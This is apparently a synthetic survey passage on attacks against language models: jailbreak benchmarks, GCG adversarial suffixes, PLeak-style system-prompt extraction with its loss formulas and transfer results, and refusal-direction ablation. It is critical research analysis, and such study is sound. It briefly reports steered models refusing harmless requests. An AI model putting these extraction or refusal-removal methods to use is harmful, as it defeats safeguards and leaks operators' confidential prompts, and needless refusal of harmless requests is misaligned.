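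### How much open models differ under one protocol

Mazeika and colleagues built the HarmBench benchmark to make results comparable. They fixed the requests, the reply length and the judge, and ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. Of the 400 text requests, half are standard requests like those in AdvBench. A quarter are contextual requests, which come with background material, such as a profile of a particular voter to accompany a request for a misleading email to her. The remaining quarter ask for copyrighted text.

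For everything except copyright, the judge is a version of Llama 2 that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. It counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the code the model writes would not run. This separates a model's willingness to answer from its ability, so the success rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. For copyright, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected text.

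A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | No attack, standard requests | GCG, standard | GCG, contextual | GCG, copyright | GCG, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 34.5 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.5 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 2.0 | 59.2 |
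| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 8.0 | 69.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 69.5 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The overall figures in the last column understate the differences, because hardly any attack gets a model to reproduce copyrighted text. Those requests make up a quarter of the total, so no model's overall rate can be much above 75%. On standard requests, the success rate ranges from zero to about 90%.

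The column without an attack is needed to tell how much the gradient search contributed to each success rate. Zephyr complied with 83% of the standard requests without an attack, so GCG had little refusal left to overcome. Vicuna and Zephyr have almost the same GCG score, but the suffix added nearly 70 percentage points on Vicuna and fewer than eight on Zephyr.

GCG succeeded more often on contextual requests than on standard ones for most of these models. Mazeika and colleagues consider contextual requests more serious because their answers are harder to find elsewhere. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and 20 contextual ones, and found half of the AdvBench answers but none of the contextual ones. However, the models also refused contextual requests less often before any attack. Vicuna complied with 52% of them, so part of the difference comes from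 gaps in refusal training rather than from the suffix.

A low GCG rate doesn't make a model safe from other attacks. On Orca 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 56% of the standard requests, while AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 97.5%. GCG did better on Llama 2 7B, with 34.5% to AutoDAN's 0.5%. A stronger example is the model in the last row of the table, which was trained with R2D2, a method that continually generates new GCG strings and teaches the model to refuse them. R2D2 cut the overall GCG rate to 5.5%, but TAP, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded on 60.8%.

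HarmBench also casts doubt on the 2023 finding that universal suffixes succeed more often than separate ones. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 20.0% of the standard requests when it optimised one suffix for many requests, and on 34.5% when it optimised a separate suffix for each.

### Model size and the type of request

Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within six model families that ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The Llama 2 results are typical, with the 70-billion version slightly easier to attack than the 13-billion one. Robustness varied far more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

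Tan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after they attacked three small or medium-sized models. They also compared two ways of judging the replies and added a second set of requests, 100 prompts for harmful scripts that GPT-4o had written. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Requests and judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | gpt-oss-20b |
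|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal phrases | 93.3 (2.1) | 68.7 (5.1) | not usable |
| AdvBench, GPT-4o | 62.6 (3.5) | 39.9 (3.2) | 4.0 (2.0) |
| Coding, refusal phrases | 92.7 (2.4) | 80.6 (3.5) | not usable |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 66.1 (4.4) | 63.4 (3.9) | 12.3 (4.2) |

Scoring replies with the list of refusal phrases raises the measured success rate by 17 to 31 percentage points on the two smaller models. The list failed completely on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers, because the thinking rarely contains the listed phrases. Tan and colleagues therefore scored that model only with GPT-4o, a semantic judge that assesses the content of a reply instead of looking for certain words. GPT-4o can also be wrong, but not simply because a model complies with "I'm afraid this is risky, but" or refuses without apologising.

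The success rate is lower for larger models in every row, but with only three models, this order would occur by chance one time in six if size had no effect. The models also differ in safety training, and gpt-oss-20b is the only one that reasons before it answers. A longer search might have jailbroken it more often.

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Cakar and colleagues attacked four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with Soft-GCG, a continuous relaxation that gradually forces each position towards a single token. The success rate was 100% on the 270-million-parameter version, 58% at one billion, 34% at four billion and 0% at 12 billion. The effect of size may be weaker than these rates suggest, because the researchers judged replies only with a list of refusal phrases. The smallest model became incoherent under attack, and this method counts incoherent text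 as a success because it contains no refusal. The researchers also did not try a larger budget on the 12-billion version, because they lacked computing power and were concerned about safety.

Small models may well be easier to attack with a short search. This would be consistent with HarmBench's results if the effect fades above about 7 billion parameters. A proper test would compare models of several sizes from one family, increase the search budget until the success rate stopped rising, and use a semantic judge throughout.

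The coding results are also weaker than they look, because the difference between coding and AdvBench requests is within the margin of error on Qwen and large only on Llama. Tan and colleagues suggest that reasoning itself creates the weakness, because a model that checks whether its answer would be harmful has more trouble judging code. That may apply to gpt-oss-20b, but it can't explain the pattern in general, since the biggest gap is on Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a reasoning model. The coding requests may simply be less obviously harmful. One is for a script that deletes audit logs on a server, which an administrator might have a legitimate reason to write. Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove requests with such innocent uses from HarmBench, because developers are unlikely to want a model to refuse them.

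### What measurements from 2026 add

Much of the 2026 work still attacks old models. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 or 2024, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The standard suffix succeeded on 94% of the requests with Mistral, 91% with Vicuna, 45% with Qwen2.5, 40% with Llama 2 and 11% with an early DeepSeek model.

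They also searched for strings to put before the request instead of after it. This raised the success rate on Qwen2.5 to 60% but lowered it to 71% on Mistral, so neither position is better in general. Trying each string made for the front in both positions raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, partly because it gave each string two tries instead of one.

The low figure for DeepSeek is probably due to a failure of the search. Strings optimised on DeepSeek worked on at most 15% of requests, even with both positions allowed. Under the same rule, strings optimised on Qwen2.5 worked on DeepSeek for 28% of requests. The search on DeepSeek therefore missed more effective strings, despite having full access to the model's weights. This means a white-box success rate is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is.

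Llama-2-7B-chat appears in so many studies that it shows how far the published rates can differ for one model and one attack. All the figures below are for GCG with a separate suffix for each request:

| Study | Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | reasonable attempt, with human judgement | 56% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 40% |
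| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 standard requests from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 34.5% |
| Liao and Sun | 30 from AdvBench | refusal phrases and Beaver-Cost | 20% |

The short run by Wan and colleagues, which used a human annotator, had a success rate of only 4.2%. Some of this range comes from differences in the judges, the requests and the lengths of the searches, and some from chance, given only 30 requests. A 20-point gap between two models in different papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

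There is little evidence on newer models, and some of it concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG strings for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, and universal strings 47.5%. Gradient search can evidently still steer this newer model, but these figures are not jailbreak rates, because the attacker's task need not be one that the model was trained to refuse.

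Jailbreak rates for open reasoning models are even scarcer. The 4.0% and 12.3% rates for gpt-oss-20b come from a deliberately limited search, and the standard objective may be poorly suited to such a model. A reasoning model can begin with an agreeable phrase, then consider whether the request is harmful and refuse in its final answer. The second factor in the formula above may therefore be much lower than on Llama 2. Testing this would require a longer search with a target suited to the model, and separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer.

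## System-prompt extraction as the target: the objective, the success rates and the transfer tests

A jailbreak has to force only the opening of the reply, but system-prompt extraction has to force the whole reply. The attacker also doesn't know the hidden prompt, so they can't directly use it as the target y in the token-forcing loss.

### Optimising for an unknown text

The usual way round this is to optimise on shadow system prompts, sample prompts that the attacker does know. The attacker puts each sample in front of the string, as a real application would, and measures how probable the model makes an exact repetition of the sample. Let D be the collection of samples and p one of them, with n_p tokens. Hui and colleagues use the loss

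L(s) = −Σ (1/n_p) × log P(p | p, s), summed over the prompts p in D

The prompt p appears twice because it is both an input to the model and the target output. Dividing by n_p gives an average loss per token, so long prompts don't dominate the sum.

The attacker writes every target phrase for a universal jailbreak string in advance. A single extraction string has to make the model copy whatever text comes before it, including text the attacker has never seen.

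Geiping and colleagues optimize nearly the same objective with GCG. At each iteration, they draw a random batch of sample prompts and score all the candidate strings on that batch. If each candidate had its own batch, one could score best just because its prompts were easier to copy.

The search can also lower this loss without making the model copy its system prompt. If every sample began with the words "You are a", a string could make that phrase likely whatever the system prompt contained. Researchers therefore test the finished string on system prompts that the search did not use. When these resemble the samples, the attacker needs very few. Hui and colleagues optimised a string on two role-play prompts for Llama 2, and it recovered 40.1% of the unseen role-play prompts exactly. With eight samples, the rate rose to 72.8%.

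### Why copying is harder than agreeing

Suppose that the model produces the right token with probability q at every step. The probability of an exact copy of n tokens is then

P(exact copy) = qⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per token reproduces a 20-token text exactly 82% of the time and a 100-token text only 37% of the time. The longest prompts in the tests by Hui and colleagues average about 190 tokens, and the model would reproduce a text of that length exactly 15% of the time. To copy 100 tokens correctly nine times out of ten, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per token.

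A jailbreak has to force only an opening of perhaps 20 tokens, and an error there may not matter, since the model can agree in slightly different words and still go on to answer. An exact copy of a system prompt fails if one word is wrong. The loss hardly reflects such errors, because 99% accuracy corresponds to a loss of only 0.01 per token.

The formula assumes that the program draws each token at random according to its probability. If the program instead always takes the most probable token, it will always choose one with a probability of 99%. Hui and colleagues compared several ways of generating text from Llama 2, and their results fit this difference. Random sampling reproduced 55.7% of the prompts exactly, which for prompts of that length corresponds to roughly 99% accuracy per token. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, reproduced 97.1%. The same string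 can therefore have a mediocre or nearly perfect success rate, depending on a setting that the application's developer controls.

The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that every token is equally hard. Hui and colleagues recovered 99.0% of the 190-token prompts exactly with a string optimised on OPT, an open model from 2022. A constant accuracy per token would have to exceed 99.99% to produce that result. More likely, the model rarely makes a mistake once it has begun to copy, so the string mainly has to start the copying.

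### Llama 2 with an instruction to keep the secret

Geiping and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat after adding a line to the system prompt telling the model not to leak its instructions under any circumstances. The string they feature in the paper scored 90.4% on unseen system prompts. Another string, which also made the model write a command to email the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary tool, scored 54.7%.

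Both scores are averages of text overlap over 50 replies, not rates of exact recovery.

The researchers also restricted the tokens that the search could use, partly to see whether an attack could work without any ordinary words. The results for individual strings, in per cent:

| Model | Tokens allowed | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ASCII (plain keyboard characters), first string | 69.1 |
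| Llama-2-7B-chat | ASCII, second string | 72.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Symbols and punctuation only | 80.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Non-Latin scripts and symbols | 82.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Chinese characters only | 63.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | No special restriction | 61.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | No special restriction | 40.2 |

The symbol-only strings did better than the ASCII strings, although they were drawn from 1,582 tokens instead of 25,420. Many of those symbols are also ASCII characters, so the ASCII search could have used them and evidently missed some good combinations. Restricting the search to English words, or excluding the brackets and keywords of computer code, made the attack less effective. However, each row of the table describes a single string, and another run with the same tokens could easily have scored several points higher or lower.

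The scores in the table and the 90.4% figure come from different collections of system prompts, so they aren't directly comparable. The larger Llama model scores 7 to 11 points lower than the smaller one does with its two ASCII strings, which are the right comparison. Because there is only one string for the larger model, this is weak evidence that size helps a model resist extraction.

Vicuna scored low even though it is one of the easiest chat models to jailbreak. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's refusal training, and Vicuna's developers gave it little. Extraction depends on a separate property, whether a string can make the model copy its prompt. Hui and colleagues also got their lowest average score on Vicuna, using a smaller version and many more prompts, so the low score is probably not just the result of one unlucky string.

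### PLeak's longer targets and matching replies

The attack that Hui and colleagues designed, PLeak, adds two ideas to the basic objective. The first concerns the search. With a target of 100 or 200 tokens, the summed loss gives the search little guidance about where to begin, and improvements late in the text are useless if the model never starts to copy. PLeak therefore begins with only the first t tokens of each sample prompt:

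L(s, t) = −Σ (1/t) × log P(first t tokens of p | p, s), summed over the prompts p in D

The program lowers this loss much as GCG does. When no token swap lowers the loss further, the program increases t and continues from the current string, until the target covers the whole of the longest sample. Samples shorter than t drop out of the sum. DeGCG takes a similar approach to jailbreaks.

Some evidence suggests that these gradual steps matter. When Hui and colleagues enlarged the steps until a single one covered an average prompt, the attack recovered fewer prompts in full. In their comparisons, attacks that optimise the whole text at once also did much worse than PLeak, though they differ from it in other ways too.

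The second idea is to compare replies. A model often adds text around the copy, such as a greeting or an offer of further help, so the attacker can't tell from one reply which part is the prompt. PLeak sends several different strings, compares every pair of replies and keeps the longest text that two of them share. For example, if a gardening assistant gives its system prompt after a greeting in one reply and before a question about roses in another, the text the two replies share is the system prompt.

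Matching replies don't prove that the attacker has recovered the system prompt, because a model could give the same refusal twice or invent the same plausible prompt twice. Hui and colleagues suggest that the attacker could also build a copy of the application with the recovered prompt and compare its answers with those of the original, but they leave this check for later work.

### Offline scores

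Hui and colleagues first tested PLeak on applications they built from five models and five sets of system prompts. The sets contain role-play instructions and four kinds of language task: judging financial news, judging film reviews, reading comprehension, and questions about social situations. In these tests the attacker optimised the string on the same model the application used, so only the system prompt was unknown. The search took two hours on an A100.

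They compared PLeak with two sets of handwritten queries, one by Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and one by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They also adapted GCG and AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm for jailbreaks, to the extraction objective. The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly, averaged over the five sets, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-J | OPT | Falcon | Llama 2 | Vicuna | All five |
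|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, Perez and Ribeiro | 1.9 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 27.3 | 9.4 |
| Handwritten, Zhang and colleagues | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 24.5 | 8.1 |
| Adapted GCG | 21.4 | 31.5 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 6.3 | 19.9 | 4.8 | 18.5 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| PLeak | 89.6 | 94.3 | 83.0 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 82.4 |

PLeak's lead is too large to come from chance, and the scoring favoured any other method that had several queries, because a single matching reply counted as a success.

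GCG's average depends heavily on the role-play prompts. It recovered about half of them (98.4% on OPT), but its average on the other four sets is about 12%. Hui and colleagues point out that the role-play prompts all follow a similar pattern, which makes it easier to find one string that works on all of them. PLeak's average hardly changes when the role-play prompts are left out, so its advantage is clearest on the sets where the prompts follow a standard phrase less closely.

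Exact match can also make an attack look weaker than it is. PLeak's lowest score is 32.7%, for Llama 2 on the questions about social situations. These prompts are the shortest, averaging about 23 tokens, so by the arithmetic above they should be the easiest to extract. But 87.1% of the replies contained the whole prompt, so most of the failures were complete copies with extra text.

The choice of models is a bigger weakness. GPT-J and OPT date from 2021 and 2022 and had no training to follow instructions or to refuse. The paper's names for two other models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, are also those of base models. A base model continues text, so it may answer a handwritten request to repeat its instructions with more requests. The near-zero scores of the handwritten queries on OPT are therefore poor evidence that such queries are weak in general. On Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations,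 the same queries recovered about a quarter of the prompts. PLeak still did far better there, but that comparison covers only one chat model from 2023, and the applications did not refuse by default.

### Transfer between models and kinds of prompt

A real attacker may not know which model an application uses. To test this, Hui and colleagues optimised strings on each of four models and tried them on the other three. In one test the shadow prompts and the hidden prompts were both role-play instructions. In a harder test the attacker had only the short questions about social situations as samples, while the hidden prompts were still role-play instructions. Each cell gives the share of replies that contained the whole prompt, in per cent, for the easier test and then the harder one:

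| Target model | String from GPT-J | String from OPT | String from Falcon | String from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | – | 94.5 / 98.4 | 80.7 / 39.2 | 91.7 / 71.3 |
| OPT | 98.4 / 86.6 | – | 99.6 / 62.5 | 100 / 99.4 |
| Falcon | 63.4 / 75.9 | 86.6 / 55.2 | – | 95.3 / 96.8 |
| Llama 2 | 81.4 / 77.5 | 93.3 / 74.8 | 78.7 / 72.0 | – |

The average score is 89% in the easier test and 76% in the harder one. According to the paper's text, every score in the easier test is above 80% except the one from GPT-J to Falcon, but its table also shows 78.7% from Falcon to Llama 2. This small error doesn't change the general result.

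Strings from Llama 2 transferred best. One recovered 93.3% of prompts exactly on Falcon, compared with 59.5% for the string that PLeak had optimised on Falcon itself, whose output more often included additional text. As with the jailbreak strings for DeepSeek, a search with full access to a model can miss strings that work better on it.

These rates are high for strings optimised on another model, perhaps because every language model learns to repeat earlier text, so a string that triggers copying in one model has a good chance of doing so in another. But the table omits Vicuna, the only model in the study that its developers clearly trained for conversation. It therefore shows transfer only among models with little or no refusal training, and a model that refuses to reveal its prompt could behave differently.

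The kind of sample prompt an attacker optimises on can matter more than the model. Hui and colleagues kept the model fixed as Llama 2 and varied only the sets of prompts. The financial-news and film-review sets contain worked examples after the instruction, while the other three contain only instructions. Strings optimised on the sets with examples recovered between 88.6% and 99.6% of the prompts in every other set. Transfer in the opposite direction was much worse. A string optimised on the questions about social situations recovered only 23.3% of the film-review prompts, and one optimised on the reading-comprehension set recovered 24.1%. An attacker who guesses wrongly how the hidden prompt is structured can lose most of the attack's effect.

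Extraction was also less successful in other languages. On Llama 2 with film-review prompts, strings optimised on English samples recovered 75.5% of English system prompts exactly, compared with 57.4% of Chinese ones and 48.9% of German ones. The paper nevertheless describes the Chinese and German results as on a par with English.

### Fifty applications on Poe

The best-known result is from live applications. Hui and colleagues chose 50 applications at random from those on Poe whose system prompts were public, so that they could check the answers. The prompts averaged 97 tokens. The strings came from Llama 2 and role-play samples, and the applications ran on models the researchers couldn't identify. The results, in per cent:

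| Method | Reply contains the whole prompt | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, Perez and Ribeiro | 16 | 2 |
| Handwritten, Zhang and colleagues | 24 | 20 |
| Adapted GCG | 10 | 8 |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 26 | 18 |
| PLeak, one string | 60 | 42 |
| PLeak, several strings | 72 | 68 |

The 68% amounts to 34 of 50 applications. With so small a sample, the true rate for similar applications could be from about 54% to 79%, but even 54% is far above the 20% for the best handwritten queries. Adapted GCG did worst on the looser measure because its strings made the unfamiliar models produce nonsense symbols.

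Using several strings raised exact recovery by 26 percentage points but raised the share of replies that contained the whole prompt by only 12 points. More than half of the gain in exact recovery therefore came from removing surplus text, and the rest came from having more tries.

It is less clear how much the gradient search contributed. PLeak's queries also asked for the prompt in a slightly altered form that the attacker could reverse, in case an application blocked replies containing its own prompt. Hui and colleagues estimate that this request raised the share of replies containing the whole prompt by about 50 percentage points, and they list it as one of two reasons for PLeak's lead over the handwritten queries. Without it, PLeak's 60% and 72% would fall to something like 10% and 22%, about the level of the other methods. The comparison on Poe did not add the same request to the handwritten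 queries, as a fair test of the search would.

The use of public prompts is another limitation, because developers who hide their prompts often tell the model to keep them secret, and those who publish them have no reason to. Hui and colleagues report that PLeak worked equally well with public and private prompts, but they tested this on an application of their own, which can't represent the thousands of applications on the platform whose prompts are confidential.

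The 68% also cannot be taken as a rate of transfer to closed models, because Poe's applications could run on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 or Llama 2, and nobody outside the platform knew how many used each. Those that used Llama 2 would have been a much easier test, because the strings came from that model. Hui and colleagues reported the leaks to Poe in December 2023, so all of these models are now several generations old.

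### Evidence from newer models

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, reran PLeak as part of a test of their own defence. They used its released code and a public collection of role-play prompts. They also ran LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write extraction queries. Without any defence, the shares of prompts recovered exactly were, in per cent:

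| Attack | GPT-2 | Falcon3 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 73 | 73 | 92 | 95 |
| LeakAgent | 89 | 84 | 89 | 95 |

This independent rerun shows that PLeak's high scores don't depend on its developers' set-up. The scores on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 are also higher than the 72.8% that Hui and colleagues measured on Llama 2 with role-play prompts. Models that follow instructions better may be easier to trick into repeating their system prompts.

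However, the test included no models from 2025 or 2026, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other three from 2024. Even adapted GCG did well on the role-play prompts in the original study, and the newer models may have seen this public collection in training, which would make its prompts easier to repeat. The table doesn't compare surrogates, so it adds little on transfer. The researchers were also presenting a defence, so they had no reason to make the undefended attack look weak.

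A table in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* gives PLeak scores of 0.595 on Falcon and 0.728 on Llama with role-play prompts. Both are identical to three decimal places to the exact-match scores that Hui and colleagues published, so they are almost certainly copied and shouldn't count as a second replication. The paper's own contribution is a handwritten query that prompts the model to reason in steps. On Llama 3, the query recovered about 99% of short system prompts and 92% of long ones.

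Optimised extraction strings have had little public testing on recent closed models. The closest evidence concerns prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* optimised GCG strings on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, using only tasks on which the strings had worked at least sometimes on the original. The universal strings succeeded 36.0% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was below 2%. Extraction strings might transfer better, because copying a prompt is simpler than carrying out an attacker's instructions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that success rates from 2023 models still hold.

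*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) gives a possible reason for poor transfer. Its researchers wrote their queries by hand because they thought optimised prompts often lack coherence and GPT models can't interpret them. That fits the nonsense from adapted GCG on Poe, but it applies less well to PLeak, whose queries for Poe were mostly readable English.

An attacker may need only readable queries to extract a system prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including Poe and OpenAI's GPT Store. They took their queries from open-source security communities and used no gradient search. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, and the rate on each platform was between 81.0% and 93.5%.

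This is far above the 20% that the best handwritten queries achieved on Poe in the earlier study, but the two measurements differ. Yang and colleagues sent each query ten times, which gave every application many chances to leak. They also had no public prompts to compare with, so they asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise they required a consistent answer in at least seven of ten replies and the agreement of two researchers who read the logs. A prompt that the model consistently made up could pass that check, and a copy with a few wrong words certainly could. Newer models and better queries probably also explain part of the increase. A direct comparison would need both kinds of query, with the same number of tries, on current applications whose true prompts the researchers know.

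## What successful strings do inside the model

A success rate doesn't show why a string works. Anyone who has the model's weights can look for the reason by recording its activations as it processes the string. However, an activation may change during an attack without contributing to it. If researchers change the activation themselves and the reply changes too, they have evidence that the activation affects the reply.

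A language model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last tokens before the reply belong to the chat template, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the vector of the final one. A suffix comes before the template tokens, so it can affect that word only through what the attention heads carry to them.

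### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what distinguishes requests that a model refuses from requests that it answers. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, at a given layer and template token, and took the difference:

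r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Every combination of layer and token gives a candidate. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests while changing little else. To remove this direction, a program alters every activation x as the model runs:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends in that direction. In two dimensions, if r̂ is (1, 0), the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2).

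The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing r from their activations made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse even harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These effects are strong evidence that r plays a causal role in refusal.

The result suggested that an attacker could stop a model from refusing by changing only one component of vectors that have thousands, without changing what the model knows or how it writes. Arditi and colleagues could build the change permanently into the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

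Removing the direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing, however. With it removed, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. The rates for the 70-billion-parameter version were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models complied at nearly the same rate with and without a system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on the smallest Qwen model. Activations on harmful requests still pointed strongly along the refusal direction after a random suffix, but looked much like activations on harmless requests after the adversarial one. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This analysis only recorded activations, for one suffix on one small model, so it suggests how a suffix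 might work but doesn't establish it.

### Refusal has more than one dimension

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found whole sets of them, which they call cones. A cone starts from several directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other, and contains every mixture

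r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

Mixtures drawn from the cone also control refusal. All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, though more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Several directions could still act on the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. They therefore looked for directions where removing one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the one before. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together worked better than removing the direction found by averaging. This is good evidence for several mechanisms, although the search used the same target answers for all the directions and may have missed more distinct ones.

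They then used GCG to test whether text can suppress one of these independent directions, adding a term to the usual loss that rewarded a suffix for doing so. The resulting suffixes suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. A suffix can therefore act on a direction other than the original one, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary GCG suffixes do so. The usual loss may also account for some of the 36%.

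Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, included refusals unrelated to safety, such as replies to incomplete questions or to requests that a model can't carry out. They computed directions for 11 categories of refusal on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with some leading to moral objections and others to short expressions of confusion.

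Removing directions gave a less uniform result. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into other replies, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from general safety requests did so for only 2% to 14% of the same mixed pool. This low rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The mixed-category result suggests that removing a single direction can disable most refusals if the requests used to compute it are varied enough.

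Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbroken model's activations can still represent a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that three attacks without GCG suffixes weakened the two directions in different combinations, so an explanation of one kind of jailbreak may not apply to another.

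### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) conducted the most detailed study of GCG suffixes, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, including some from intermediate steps of the search, and tried each on 741 harmful requests. A suffix's universality is the share of these requests on which it works. Although each suffix came from a search on a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

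To find how suffixes act, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens, while blocking other routes caused failure only occasionally. This is partly because of how the model is built, since the suffix can affect the first word of the reply only through the template tokens.

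In a second, more informative version of the test, the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply, so the suffix no longer had to produce it, and left open the direct route from the suffix to the reply. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The suffix must therefore do more at those tokens than make the model agree.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This made the failed attack succeed in most of 300 pairs. The copied vectors contain information from both the request and the suffix, so the result shows where the decisive information is but doesn't prove that all of it came from the suffix.

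The researchers then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. Let Y be the attention output at the last template token in some layer. It is a sum of vectors, one from each token up to that point. If Y_T is the sum of the vectors from part T of the prompt, the dominance of T is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all the parts add up to one. In an invented example with two dimensions, the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). Their sum, Y, is (4, 2), and Y · Y is 20. The suffix scores 14/20, or 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2.

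On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution nearly vanished in some layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Hijacking could explain why the refusal direction weakens, since little information about the harmful request reaches the tokens from which the reply starts.

More universal suffixes also tend to hijack more strongly. The rank correlation between universality and hijacking strength was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 and 0.62 across 100 on Qwen2.5. It persisted even when only attacks that ended in a refusal were counted, so it isn't merely a by-product of success. But a correlation of this size leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained, and it can't show that stronger hijacking makes a suffix universal.

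Changing the strength of the hijacking gives better evidence. To strengthen it, the researchers added a term to the GCG loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the template tokens. To suppress it, they found the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to those tokens and cut each to a tenth. They tested this suppression on 1,500 existing attack prompts, chosen so that 60% succeeded beforehand. The results, in per cent:

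| Model | Average universality, GCG | Average universality, hijacking rewarded | Success before suppression | Success after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
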